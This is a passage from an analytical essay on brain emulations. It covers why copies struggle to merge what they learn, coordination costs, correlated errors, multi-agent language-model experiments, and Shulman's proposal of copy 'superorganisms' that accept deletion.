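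Two copies may also store the same lesson in different places. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1. A warning smell reaches two such neurons, P and Q, through connections of strength 0.6, so neither fires. If either fired, the chemist would stop the reaction. One copy learns to stop by strengthening its connection to P to 1.2, and another by strengthening its connection to Q to 1.2. Averaging the two copies gives both connections a strength of 0.9, so neither neuron fires and the merged chemist ignores the smell, although both copies had learned to act on it. Artificial networks vary in a similar way. In an informal question session, the physicist Stephen Wolfram remarks that a second network will not have the same pattern of activity as the first, and that the differences can be subtle (*Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM June 12 2026 Transcript*, 2026).

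Averaging also dilutes anything that only one copy knows. If one copy in 1,000 strengthens a connection from 0.6 to 1.2 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average is 0.6006. Adding up the changes instead would preserve that lesson in full. But if all 1,000 copies had strengthened the connection by the same amount, adding their changes would take it from 0.6 to about 600.

The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the brain. Suppose a laboratory thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, and a reaction should run at 80 degrees. One copy learns to subtract 10 from the reading, while another learns to aim for a reading of 90. Each runs the reaction at the right temperature, but a brain with both habits in full would run it at 90 degrees. Averaging the habits would work here, since the merged chemist would subtract 5 and aim for 85, but averaging lost the lesson about the smell.

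Anyone writing a program to merge the copies would therefore need to know what each change does in its own brain before choosing how to combine it with others. That requires understanding how the parts of a brain produce thought, and a team can build an emulation without understanding this.

These examples do not prove that merging is impossible. Real brains may store lessons with enough redundancy to survive some averaging. Two copies that had been apart for only an hour might also differ so little that averaging would do no harm, though they would have learned little worth merging.

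### How artificial networks pool what they learn

Engineers routinely combine what many instances of an artificial neural network learn. In the usual method of training on many chips, each group of chips holds an identical instance of the network and works through a different batch of examples. It calculates how every connection should change to reduce the errors on its own batch. The software then averages these proposed changes and applies the result to every instance:

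new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here w stands for the connection strengths, η for the step size, and g₁ to gₙ for the gradients. Each gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the error fastest on one of the n batches. After each step all the instances are identical again, so they never diverge enough to need merging. The method requires calculating every proposed change for the same network. It also requires a numerical measure of error, and nobody has a comparable measure for a chemist's year of research.

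Another method is closer to the situation of copies. Engineers take one trained model, tune several versions of it separately and average their connection strengths. The averaged model can perform at least as well as the best single version. This tends to work when the versions stay close to the original model. It often fails when training has moved them far apart, and a plain average of two networks trained from different random starting points is usually useless.

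Copies of an emulation would also share a starting point, so the success of this method gives some reason to hope that their learning could be merged. It is unclear whether a year of battery research would count as a small or large change, and nobody can test this without an emulation that learns. A living brain also grows and prunes connections, whereas tuning a network usually changes only the strengths of a fixed set of connections.

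Language models mostly avoid this problem because their connections usually stay fixed while people use them. Ten thousand instances of one model differ only in the text each is working with, and software can copy that text from one instance to another. Emulated chemists could not share what they learn this way, because their connections have to change for them to remember anything for long. Fixed connections also limit language models, since anything useful an instance discovers during a task stays only in its text unless developers later train the model on it.

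### Joining minds

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the most developed argument that minds could be joined. It proposes connecting brains to each other while they run, which would avoid having to average two finished files. It defines a coalesced mind as one formed from two or more separate minds through artificial connections like those already inside each brain. Eventually, anything that one mind could consciously recall would be available to the others. In lighter versions, the minds would only exchange information from time to time.

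They give the example of an economist joined to a physicist. There may be a link between a phenomenon in economics and one in physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could find it by talking, but they would first have to know that this part of their knowledge was worth explaining. If they were joined, they could notice it with little effort. Copies that had specialised in batteries and antibiotics would have the same difficulty, and the same reason to be joined.

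Sotala and Valpola model coalescence, the joining of separate minds, on the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. They argue that cutting this bundle produces two minds with separate knowledge and attention, although researchers still dispute how divided such patients are. Coalescence would do the reverse, and they think it would probably need at least millions of connections. One of the implants they cite, which let a person control a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes. This gap matters much less for emulations, because engineers could add connections in software.

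The harder requirement is that each brain learn to use the other's signals. Sotala and Valpola argue that it could, because the cortex seems to use roughly one general method to process all kinds of information. When experimenters route signals from a young animal's eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area develops visual representations. Human adults can learn to see crudely through a display that stimulates the tongue. But copies of an experienced chemist would start with adult brains, and Sotala and Valpola accept that a brain loses much of this flexibility as it matures. For example, an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision may stay colour-blind, while a young child would probably recover.

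A direct connection has another disadvantage for a research group. Sotala and Valpola expect two joined brains to have a single focus of attention, so the pair would know everything either copy knew but could think about only one thing at a time. Joining a thousand copies would give up most of the benefit of having a thousand. If the pair were disconnected, each would lose access to the other's knowledge, except for what had passed between them while they were joined.

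Sotala and Valpola suggest keeping several lines of thought going with an exocortex, an artificial extension that becomes part of a person's brain and connects to other people's extensions. Memories would go into a shared store. If that store worked like the brain's own memory, it would have to "combine the synaptic changes" produced by each line of thought.

This is a milder form of the averaging problem, because copies whose changes were combined continually would never drift far apart in what they knew, much like the instances of a network in training. Someone would still have to find the right rule for combining the changes, and Sotala and Valpola say that the details depend on how the emulation is built. Their argument makes a reasonable case that merging is possible in principle, though they acknowledge that it passes over many practical and empirical questions. There is little reason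 to expect merging from the first emulations, because their builders might not know how a brain stores a memory.

Hanson suggests a more limited method, in which engineers could put matching areas of two emulated brains into matching states of activity so that one emulation could read the surface of the other's mind. This might show what a copy is currently thinking, but it would not transfer what that copy had learned. It would presumably become harder as the two brains diverged.

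### A thousand hours of listening

Copies that cannot merge their learning have to explain it to each other. Suppose each of 1,000 copies needs one hour a week to tell all the others at once what it has learned. Each copy would then have to listen for 999 hours a week, but a week has only 168. Running the copies faster would not help, because they would also have more to report each week.

Copies of one person could explain things to each other unusually quickly, because they share training and vocabulary and each knows what the others would find obvious. But even if this cut each explanation from an hour to ten minutes, hearing from all 999 others each week would take 166.5 hours, leaving an hour and a half for research and sleep. Their shared background would also help less as their specialities diverged.

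A copy that spent eight hours a week listening could follow eight others for an hour each, or 48 for ten minutes each. The group would have to write down everything else and make it easy to find. Its members would specialise, publish and search the literature, as human scientists do. They would miss many useful connections because nobody would know that a particular result was relevant.

Writing also leaves out skills that people find hard to put into words, such as telling from the look of a mixture that a reaction is about to go wrong. A copy could try to teach such a skill to the others, but the only sure way to pass on all of it would be to make more copies of itself.

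### Spurs and saved states

If an emulation works on batteries for a year, a new copy of it inherits everything it learned, including what it could not write down. Owners can take advantage of this by saving emulations at useful moments. Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly, finding the state in which it works best, and starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task. If the task needs preparation, the owner can have one copy prepare, then save it and use that state for the rest of the work. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

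Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs, and he expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in tasks of about an hour. They save hardware, but the clan gives up what they would have learned from those tasks.

This loss can cancel the saving. Suppose an emulated chip tester takes 60 minutes to run its first test, and the time falls by 10 per cent whenever its experience doubles. By the thousandth test, after almost ten doublings, it takes about 21 minutes. A spur made from the original state still takes 60 minutes. Its owner could do better by having one copy run the first 1,000 tests, saving it, and making all later spurs from that saved state.

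Research is less suited to this because its lessons vary more from one task to the next. A spur that spends an hour on a failed synthesis can leave a note that the method fails above 60 degrees, but any vague suspicion it has about the cause will probably be lost when it ends. The owner could save each spur, but after a week might have hundreds of saved states, each holding a different part of what the group had learned.

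Without a way to merge those states, the owner has to choose among them. Shulman describes teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them and using the best as the template for the next generation. Suppose 1,000 copies study for a year, and the amounts they learn are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the mean. The best copy would typically learn about 1.65 times the average. An owner who continues from that copy gets about 1.65 years' worth of ordinary learning from a combined 1,000 years of study.

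That may make sense when all the copies are studying the same course, since most of what the others learned would be repetition. If each copy has spent the year on a different research problem, the owner would do better to keep all 1,000 running and accept that no single copy will know everything.

Saving states also takes storage. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At that rate, a 12-hour working day would produce 144 saved states. At 3.5 petabytes each, they would take up 504 petabytes, more than 90 times the memory of El Capitan. Hanson is describing an economy with much cheaper hardware, so the first owners would probably save less often, or record only what had changed since the previous save.

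### Whether old copies become inflexible

An owner might want to keep the most experienced copy running indefinitely and make all new copies from it. This would eventually fail if, as Hanson expects, emulated minds become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he says they would retire after roughly a century of subjective time, as the emulation experiences it, sooner than the few centuries in his book. At the thousandfold speed he considers typical, that century would pass in little more than a month. Early hardware might run emulations at no more than five times human speed, which would give the first owners at least 20 years.

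Hanson's argument relies partly on comparisons with software and product design. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?* distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which they cannot. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. For a chemist, the content might be individual reactions and the architecture her basic way of thinking about molecules. After a century of fitting results to one theory, she might find it very hard to adopt another.

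The computer scientist Lemire (2015) objected that old software often becomes more flexible. Linux first ran on 386 PCs and, after heavy revision, now underlies Android phones and much of the internet. Hanson replied that such systems last because their core architecture still suits a stable problem, and that people usually start again when they need a different architecture. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can explain any old system that still works by saying that its architecture happened to fit. He repeated the claim in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview in which he explained why large codebases "inevitably" rot.

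The comparison with human ageing is also uncertain. In the comments collected as Overcoming Bias' *Can you think of exceptions?*, one reader attributes mental decline to biological ageing, such as the death of neurons, which an emulation would not have to reproduce. They also argue that artificial networks can use old knowledge to learn new tasks and do not seem to decay. Another reader replies that it is far from obvious that all human decline comes from ageing cells. Scientists' reluctance to abandon old theories could be inflexibility with another cause, though the readers disagree about this too.

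Ordinary careers show little sign of an early limit. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Older Workers Possess Unique Cognitive Strengths*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems peaks around age 20 and then slowly declines, while skills based on knowledge and experience often peak after 40. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Inside the Minds of Older Workers* reports that people in their fifties and sixties are generally as productive as younger colleagues. But nobody has observed a mind with 150 years of experience in a brain whose cells do not age, so Hanson's figures are guesses.

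If he is right, clans will need younger replacements. On Overcoming Bias, he suggests copying fresh scans of young humans. A clan could instead restart from a saved state, but each restart would have more to catch up on. Suppose a clan saves a chemist at 50 and retires her copies at a subjective age of 150. If a restarted copy needs ten years to catch up on a century of chemistry, it spends a tenth of its working life doing so. The next restart has two centuries to catch up on. Eventually a young chemist trained in the newer science could be better to copy, even if she were less gifted.

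## Coordination costs and shared errors among copies

Because copies cannot merge what they learn, a large group has to coordinate by talking and writing, as any human organisation does. This takes time away from research, and each copy loses more time as the group grows. Copies of one person should coordinate more easily than strangers, but they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why large groups slow down

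In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. He generalised from his experience at IBM, where he had added programmers to a late project and delayed it further. Newcomers need time to learn the project, and their colleagues have to stop work to teach them. Some tasks cannot be divided, so extra people do not speed them up. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed.

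A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 workers form 45 pairs and 1,000 workers form 499,500. Suppose each pair spends half an hour a week keeping each other informed, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Each member then has 40 − 0.5(n − 1) hours left for research. The group's total peaks at about 40 members, who together do 820 hours of research a week, about as much as 20 people who spend no time on coordination. A group of 80 would manage only 40 hours, the same as one person working alone.

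Large organisations avoid this with a hierarchy, in which most people talk only to their manager and a few colleagues. If every manager has ten direct reports, 1,000 workers need 100 managers. Those managers need ten managers above them, and those ten need one at the top. That makes 111 managers, or about 11 for every 100 workers, and the proportion barely changes in larger groups.

A hierarchy also loses information. For any one worker, 900 of the other 999 are in a different branch, connected only through the top manager. A message that follows the chain of command to one of them goes through five managers, so it is passed on six times. If each step loses 10 per cent of what matters, only 53 per cent arrives. A worker can write directly to someone in another branch, but only if she knows who needs the information.

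### What copies save

Since copies of one chemist can explain things to each other faster than strangers can, they could work in larger groups. If each pair needed three minutes a week instead of 30, the best group size in the earlier example would rise from 40 to about 400, and the group would do as much research as 200 people who never had to talk. A thousand copies would still be too many, since each would have to spend 50 hours a week talking. In a hierarchy, if each retelling lost 2 per cent of a message instead of 10, a message passed on six times would arrive 89 per cent intact.

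Managers would also know what each copy can do. If one copy needs six days for a synthesis, the others will probably need about six days too, at least until their experience diverges. A human manager with 1,000 new employees could take years to learn as much about them. The managers wouldn't need to be chemists. An owner who found one excellent research manager could run 111 copies of her, if she had also agreed to be scanned.

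Copying removes one of the causes of Brooks's law, because an owner can add a worker to a late project by copying somebody who already works on it. The new copy would know everything her source knew at the time of copying, so she would need no training. The group would still have to find her a separate part of the work, which could be difficult if the remaining steps depend on each other.

Copies should also find it easier to trust each other, because they know each other's habits and can guess why another copy is being evasive. They may still have conflicting interests.

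An owner could reduce coordination further by copying a whole team. Eight specialists who have worked together for a decade know who is careless with numbers and whose hunches to take seriously. Copying the team 125 times gives 1,000 workers with only 3,500 pairs inside the teams, and each new team works well together from the first day. If one representative of each team kept in touch with every other representative, this would add 7,750 pairs, for a total of 11,250, compared with 499,500 if every worker kept in touch with every other. But all 125 teams would have the same gaps in their knowledge.

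### How much independent judgement copies provide

The familiarity that helps copies understand each other also makes it harder for them to notice each other's mistakes. If the chemist wrongly believes that a solvent never reacts with her catalyst, every copy will use the solvent without testing it, and any copy who reviews the work will see nothing odd.

We can estimate how much this matters when a group averages its members' judgements. Suppose each of N copies estimates the yield of a reaction, the errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

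(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number of independent judgements is the number of independent estimators whose average would be equally accurate:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the correction the Kish design effect and use it for surveys in which people from the same area give similar answers. If the errors of 1,000 copies have a correlation of 0.1, the copies are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent ones. If each copy's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 1,000 independent estimates would be wrong by about 0.3 points, but the average of these copies' estimates would be wrong by about 3.2.

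As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody knows how strongly errors would correlate among copies of a person, because there are no copies to test. The correlation would probably be high on the day of copying and fall as the copies gained different experience, though beliefs formed before the scan could persist for a long time.

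Adding other originals helps much more than adding copies. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.1 for copies of the same chemist and 0.02 for different chemists. Ten different chemists, with one copy each, have an effective number of 8.5, nearly as high as that of 1,000 copies of one chemist. A hundred copies of each of the ten would have an effective number of about 35. An owner who wants good judgement should therefore pay to scan several chemists before paying for a thousand copies of one.

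The formula applies to averages, and similar reasoning applies to votes. It does not apply to a search in which one success is enough and the group can recognise it. If one copy in a thousand finds a working catalyst, the search succeeds even if the other 999 fail.

### Does variety beat ability?

People often cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page as proof that a varied group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson sets out the theorem's assumptions and argues that it proves very little.

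The theorem concerns the search for the highest point of a function. Each problem-solver is a rule that leads from a starting point to one at least as high. The theorem assumes that every solver, including the best, sometimes gets stuck below the top, but that wherever one gets stuck, another in the pool can make progress. The solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped. The theorem also assumes that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy.

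The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. A big enough random sample will include every kind of solver, so it always finds the best solution. If the pool contains enough copies, a group selected for ability will consist entirely of copies of the single best solver, and they will all get stuck where she does. Thompson objects that this does not apply to hiring, because an employer would need to be able to clone each job applicant many times.

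An employer could do that with emulations, so this objection is much weaker for them. Another of her objections still applies, which is that the condition that extra copies add nothing is artificial because it rules out a sensible division of work. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would "paint the same wall ten times over", but ten people would not. Emulated chemists could agree on how to divide their work, as people do. The theorem is therefore a fair model of problems where every copy gets stuck at the same point, but it poorly describes projects that the copies can divide.

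Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 6,840 possible solvers, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but found that groups whose members differed as much as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the benefit came from randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a reply to her article, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomisation is valuable.

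If she is right about randomness, an owner could get some of the benefit with copies of a single original by randomly assigning them different starting points. One copy might have to begin with nickel catalysts and another with enzymes, regardless of their preferences. This would be easy to do, although copies may not work well on approaches they think are hopeless.

Studies of real groups also suggest that variety does not always help. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study that reviews earlier work, variety matters more when a group estimates a quantity, while individual ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. That favours copying the best engineer for a difficult design, but using people from many clans to estimate how long the work will take.

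*DeliChess* (2026) describes a study in which people solved chess puzzles alone and then discussed them in groups. Groups gained more from discussion when their members' initial solutions differed in quality. The variety of moves initially proposed made no detectable difference. Although this is only a correlation, it suggests that discussion helps partly because weaker players can learn from stronger ones. New copies of one player would all be about equally strong, so they would have less to gain from discussion.

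### Large teams and outsiders in science

Another worry is that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupt a field with new ones. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), the best-known study of team size in science, found this pattern across more than 50 million teams. *Nature* published the study in 2019.

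Their measure of disruption depends on what later papers cite. Take a paper F, and let N_F be the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references, N_B the number that cite F and at least one of its references, and N_R the number that cite the references but not F. The disruption index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

If 60 later papers cite only F, 20 cite both F and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A positive score suggests that F has replaced the work it built on, and a negative one that people read it as an extension of that work.

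Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the finding is mostly a product of this measure. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them, which lowers D even if the team's paper is equally original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored higher. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Its mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than D does.

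In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding, which Wu also worked on. They point out that the new index can count a paper as disruptive just because it cites obscure work. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that reference has to be positive. A long list of obscure references therefore raises a paper's average score.

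One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium atoms soon after another team had produced one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. They also find that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work.

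Their examples give good reason to doubt that the new index can tell the two kinds of advance apart. They do not settle whether large teams are less original, because the older index also gives low scores to many papers that experts regard as breakthroughs. Lin and colleagues would answer that a breakthrough can develop earlier work. Neither study shows what effect adding a member to a team would have, since researchers choose their teams to suit their projects.

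The dispute matters less for copies than it might seem, because adding copies to a team doesn't add variety as adding people usually does. Huang and Xie suggest that large teams may do well partly because they combine different knowledge and backgrounds. A team of 30 new copies of one chemist would have a large team's coordination costs without that benefit. Its owner could divide it into ten teams of three, but the teams would still be alike.

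A group of copies could also discourage other people's ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field when one of its stars dies young. The star's collaborators published less in the field, consistent with the earlier study of superstar deaths. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, by an average of 8.6 per cent in the working-paper version, which covers 452 stars. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

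Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their leading positions for a bit too long, and that intellectual, social and resource barriers keep outsiders away. If one living star can have this effect, a clan that supplied half of a field's researchers and many of its referees might have a much stronger one. The effect would also have no natural end, since an owner could restart a star from a saved state whenever her older copies retired. Funders could reserve some grants for other clans, but they might ask the star's copies for advice on which outsiders to fund.

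### Copied AI workers

AI agents are the closest existing case of copied workers. They are programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions. A developer can run ten instances of one model, give them different roles and let them message each other, and researchers have measured when this helps.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the others, the agents debated with each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives the range across the four kinds.

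| Type of task | Team's success rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Common office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Software repair | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

The average difference was −0.3 per cent, so the kind of task mattered far more than the number of agents. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another looked for news and a third assessed its operations. In the game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish, but a team used much of its budget on discussion.

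Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues regard this as their most robust finding. A very able worker leaves less for colleagues to improve, so copies of the best people may gain less from working in teams. However, even an exceptional chemist may fail at most of the problems worth giving her.

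Communication grew faster than team size. The number of reasoning turns rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar test of Brooks's law on agents that build web applications, in which the cost per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose after that. These experiments are too small to show what the best team size would be for emulations.

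*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 instances of the same model. A single agent was right on 29.7 per cent of competition mathematics problems. In teams of 30, at least one agent was right on 47.1 per cent of them. But teams that chose their answer by vote gained almost nothing, because the model's most common answer was usually the one a single agent would have given.

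The models also made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Human crowds often do well on this kind of task because individual errors cancel out, but errors shared by all instances made up about 87 per cent of the models' squared error. Averaging the teams' estimates therefore reduced the typical error by only about 6 per cent. With 30 agents, the chance that at least one came within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6 to 57.3 per cent, but averaging cannot identify which estimate is good.

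Discussion can reduce the variety of a team's answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used the Kish formula to measure how many distinct answers a team effectively produced. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 instances that revised their answers alone effectively produced about six. When they debated, the number fell to about 1.8 because they copied each other. In these tests, only mixing different families of models raised the limit on this number.

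Mixing model families has limits too. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams beat their members on rough estimates but did not beat their strongest member on problems with a definite answer. Different models also share some errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models and predicted a committee's losses more accurately when they allowed for errors that occurred together. In their theoretical model, such errors leave a majority vote with a minimum error rate, however many members the committee has.

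A group can also lose a correct answer that only one member has. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) describes experiments in which AI groups that began with one correct member ended up with a wrong answer 46 to 51 per cent of the time. Human groups sometimes made the same mistake, so emulation itself would not prevent it.

Generating ideas seems no easier to scale up. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the variety of research ideas that groups of agents proposed. A group of three produced 1.03 distinct ideas per agent and a group of seven produced 0.47, so four more agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3. This may be partly because each topic had only about three very different ideas to find, a possibility the paper also examines.

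### How far the comparison holds

Emulations of one chemist would be most comparable to instances of one model on the day of copying, when they would differ from each other about as little as the instances do. A year of separate work should make the emulations' errors less alike, whereas the instances in these experiments worked on each problem only briefly and from the same fixed model. Emulations would also remember which colleague had been right last time, which could help the group recognise when a minority is right.

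The budgets also differed. Kim and colleagues gave each team no more computing than one agent, so every extra agent left less for the others. An owner who runs another copy of a chemist normally adds hardware for her. Their result shows when dividing a fixed amount of work among many agents is wasteful, but it underestimates what a group can gain from more hardware. An owner may accept this waste to finish a project sooner.

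The models may also be a poor guide to how readily an expert gives in, because language models tend to agree with whatever they have just read. A stubborn chemist might hold out against 29 copies of herself, or she might find their arguments unusually convincing because they are the arguments she would have made. There is no evidence for either outcome.

Some of the differences count against emulations, who could get bored with checking each other's work and might care who gets the credit. The experiments are best treated as evidence that copying does not provide independent judgement, which follows from the formula anyway. We cannot use them to decide how large a group of emulations should be.

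### The research that suits many copies

Copies are most useful when they can divide a problem in advance and an outside test can show who has succeeded. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of a chemist to test 10,000 compounds against a disease. A coordinator can give each copy a different ten compounds, so they never repeat each other's work and hardly need to talk. Measurements show which compounds work, so the copies' shared beliefs cannot change the results. A shared belief can still do harm earlier, if the chemist left the best compound off the original list because she was sure it would fail. Drawing up that list by a mechanical rule, or asking another clan to add to it, would reduce the risk.

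The same is true of testing variants of a chip design, searching for software faults with automatic tests, and repeating an experiment under different conditions. When researchers can improve a solution step by step, it is less obvious whether copies should work separately. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared groups that kept the best solution from people working alone with chains in which each person built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

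Copies can catch each other's careless errors, but not errors that come from beliefs they share. Suppose 95 per cent of the errors in a chemist's calculations are slips, and each reviewer has an independent one-in-two chance of missing any given slip. The other 5 per cent come from false beliefs that all her copies hold. Ten copies will catch almost all the slips but none of the other errors, so about 5 per cent of the errors remain, and 5 per cent would still remain with 1,000 copies. If five of the ten reviewers instead come from another clan, which holds only a fifth of those false beliefs, the share that remains falls to about 1.2 per cent.

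Copies are much less useful for a proof that one mind has to understand as a whole. They are also a poor source of new ideas for a field, because they would often have the same ones. This is one reason the duplication exponent, which measures how strongly research output responds to more researchers, may be lower for copies than for different people.

Copies are worst suited to choosing a research direction that nobody can test for years. If 1,000 copies vote to spend a decade on one type of battery, their agreement is worth about ten independent opinions at a correlation of 0.1, and only two at 0.5. The owner would learn more by asking 20 outside chemists, whose opinions would be worth about 14 independent ones at the 0.02 correlation assumed earlier for different chemists.

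## Groups of copies that accept deletion

Copies of one person can still have conflicting interests, if only because each may want to go on existing. Shulman considers copies that do not mind deletion, and calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. In a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared these groups to social insects. In a paper from the same year, he argued that superorganisms would be more productive than copies who care about their own survival, so competition would favour them.

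### A single gain and a growing one

Shulman's first proposal is peak-state copying, in which each short task goes to a fresh copy of an emulation saved at its most productive. The severalfold gain he expects is plausible, because people get tired, distracted or bored, and do no work while they sleep. Suppose a chemist works eight hours a day at an average of 70 per cent of her best rate. A copy that lives as she does would do 5.6 hours' worth of her best work in 24 hours of hardware time. Fresh copies of her peak state would do 24 hours' worth in the same time, or 4.3 times as much, mostly because no hardware time would go to rest.

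An owner can make this gain only once, but gains from experiments on training could accumulate, because each round starts with the best copy from the previous round. Shulman would also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. If each round raised productivity by 5 per cent, 30 rounds would multiply it by 4.3, as much as peak-state copying does, and 60 rounds by almost 19. But the gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

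These experiments suit large clans. A month-long trial with 1,000 copies uses 83 copy-years of hardware time. If the trial makes a clan of 10,000 working copies 5 per cent more productive, the extra work makes up for that time in two months. With the same percentage gain, a clan of 50 would need 33 years.

Some improvements would work on anyone, so rivals could adopt them. Others would depend on peculiarities of the brain used in the experiments. Shulman points out that the more common the second kind is, the greater the lasting advantage for a clan that experiments on itself.

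### Testing one state and copying it

An owner also needs to know what the copies want. Shulman suggests putting copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspecting their software directly. If the copies prove loyal, the owner makes more from the same state. A human employee may learn to recognise a test, but the saved state learns nothing from tests given only to its copies. The owner can therefore repeat a test with small changes as often as necessary.

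Even a long series of tests would leave some doubt about a large group's loyalty. If copies stay loyal in 1,000 independent trials, their true rate of betrayal could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 copies that each faced one such temptation a week would betray their owner about 30 times a week. Inspecting the software would help only if engineers could recognise a motive in a brain's connections, which the builders of the first emulations might not be able to do.

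A copy's loyalties may also change after the test as it gains experience. Shulman suggests that members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could drift, and that fresh copies of the tested version would replace them. An owner could then have any number of workers with the same motives, which might matter more for soldiers and officials than for chemists.

### Why competition might favour superorganisms

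If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a superorganism that gets 4.3 times as much work from each machine could bid up hardware prices until copies who insist on rest and survival can no longer afford to run.

Shulman thinks superorganisms could also fund experiments more easily. A clan has to recover what it spends on improving an emulation, but if the improved emulation copies itself without limit, its wages soon fall to the cost of hardware. Patents and copyright might prevent this, though thieves would gain far more from pirating a worker than from pirating today's software. Members of a superorganism could limit their own numbers without relying on courts.

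A government could ban superorganisms. But Shulman cites forecasts that an economy of emulations might double within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly outgrow one that banned them.

The advantage also depends on how many good researchers would agree to take part. Suppose, as before, that a project chooses from ten million scientists and that σ, the spread of their output on a log scale, is 1. If a quarter of them would accept deletion, the best willing candidate would typically be about three-quarters as productive as the best scientist overall, and the 4.3-fold gain from peak-state copying would more than make up for this. If only one in 1,000 would accept it, as in the earlier example of consent to scanning, the loss of ability would cancel that gain.

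### Views that make deletion acceptable

Shulman appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters when we care about our future. Relation R consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions carried from one day to the next, and overlapping chains of these connections. If scientists destroyed a man on Earth and built an exact replica of him on Mars, the replica would have this relation to him, and Parfit thinks this would be about as good as ordinary survival.

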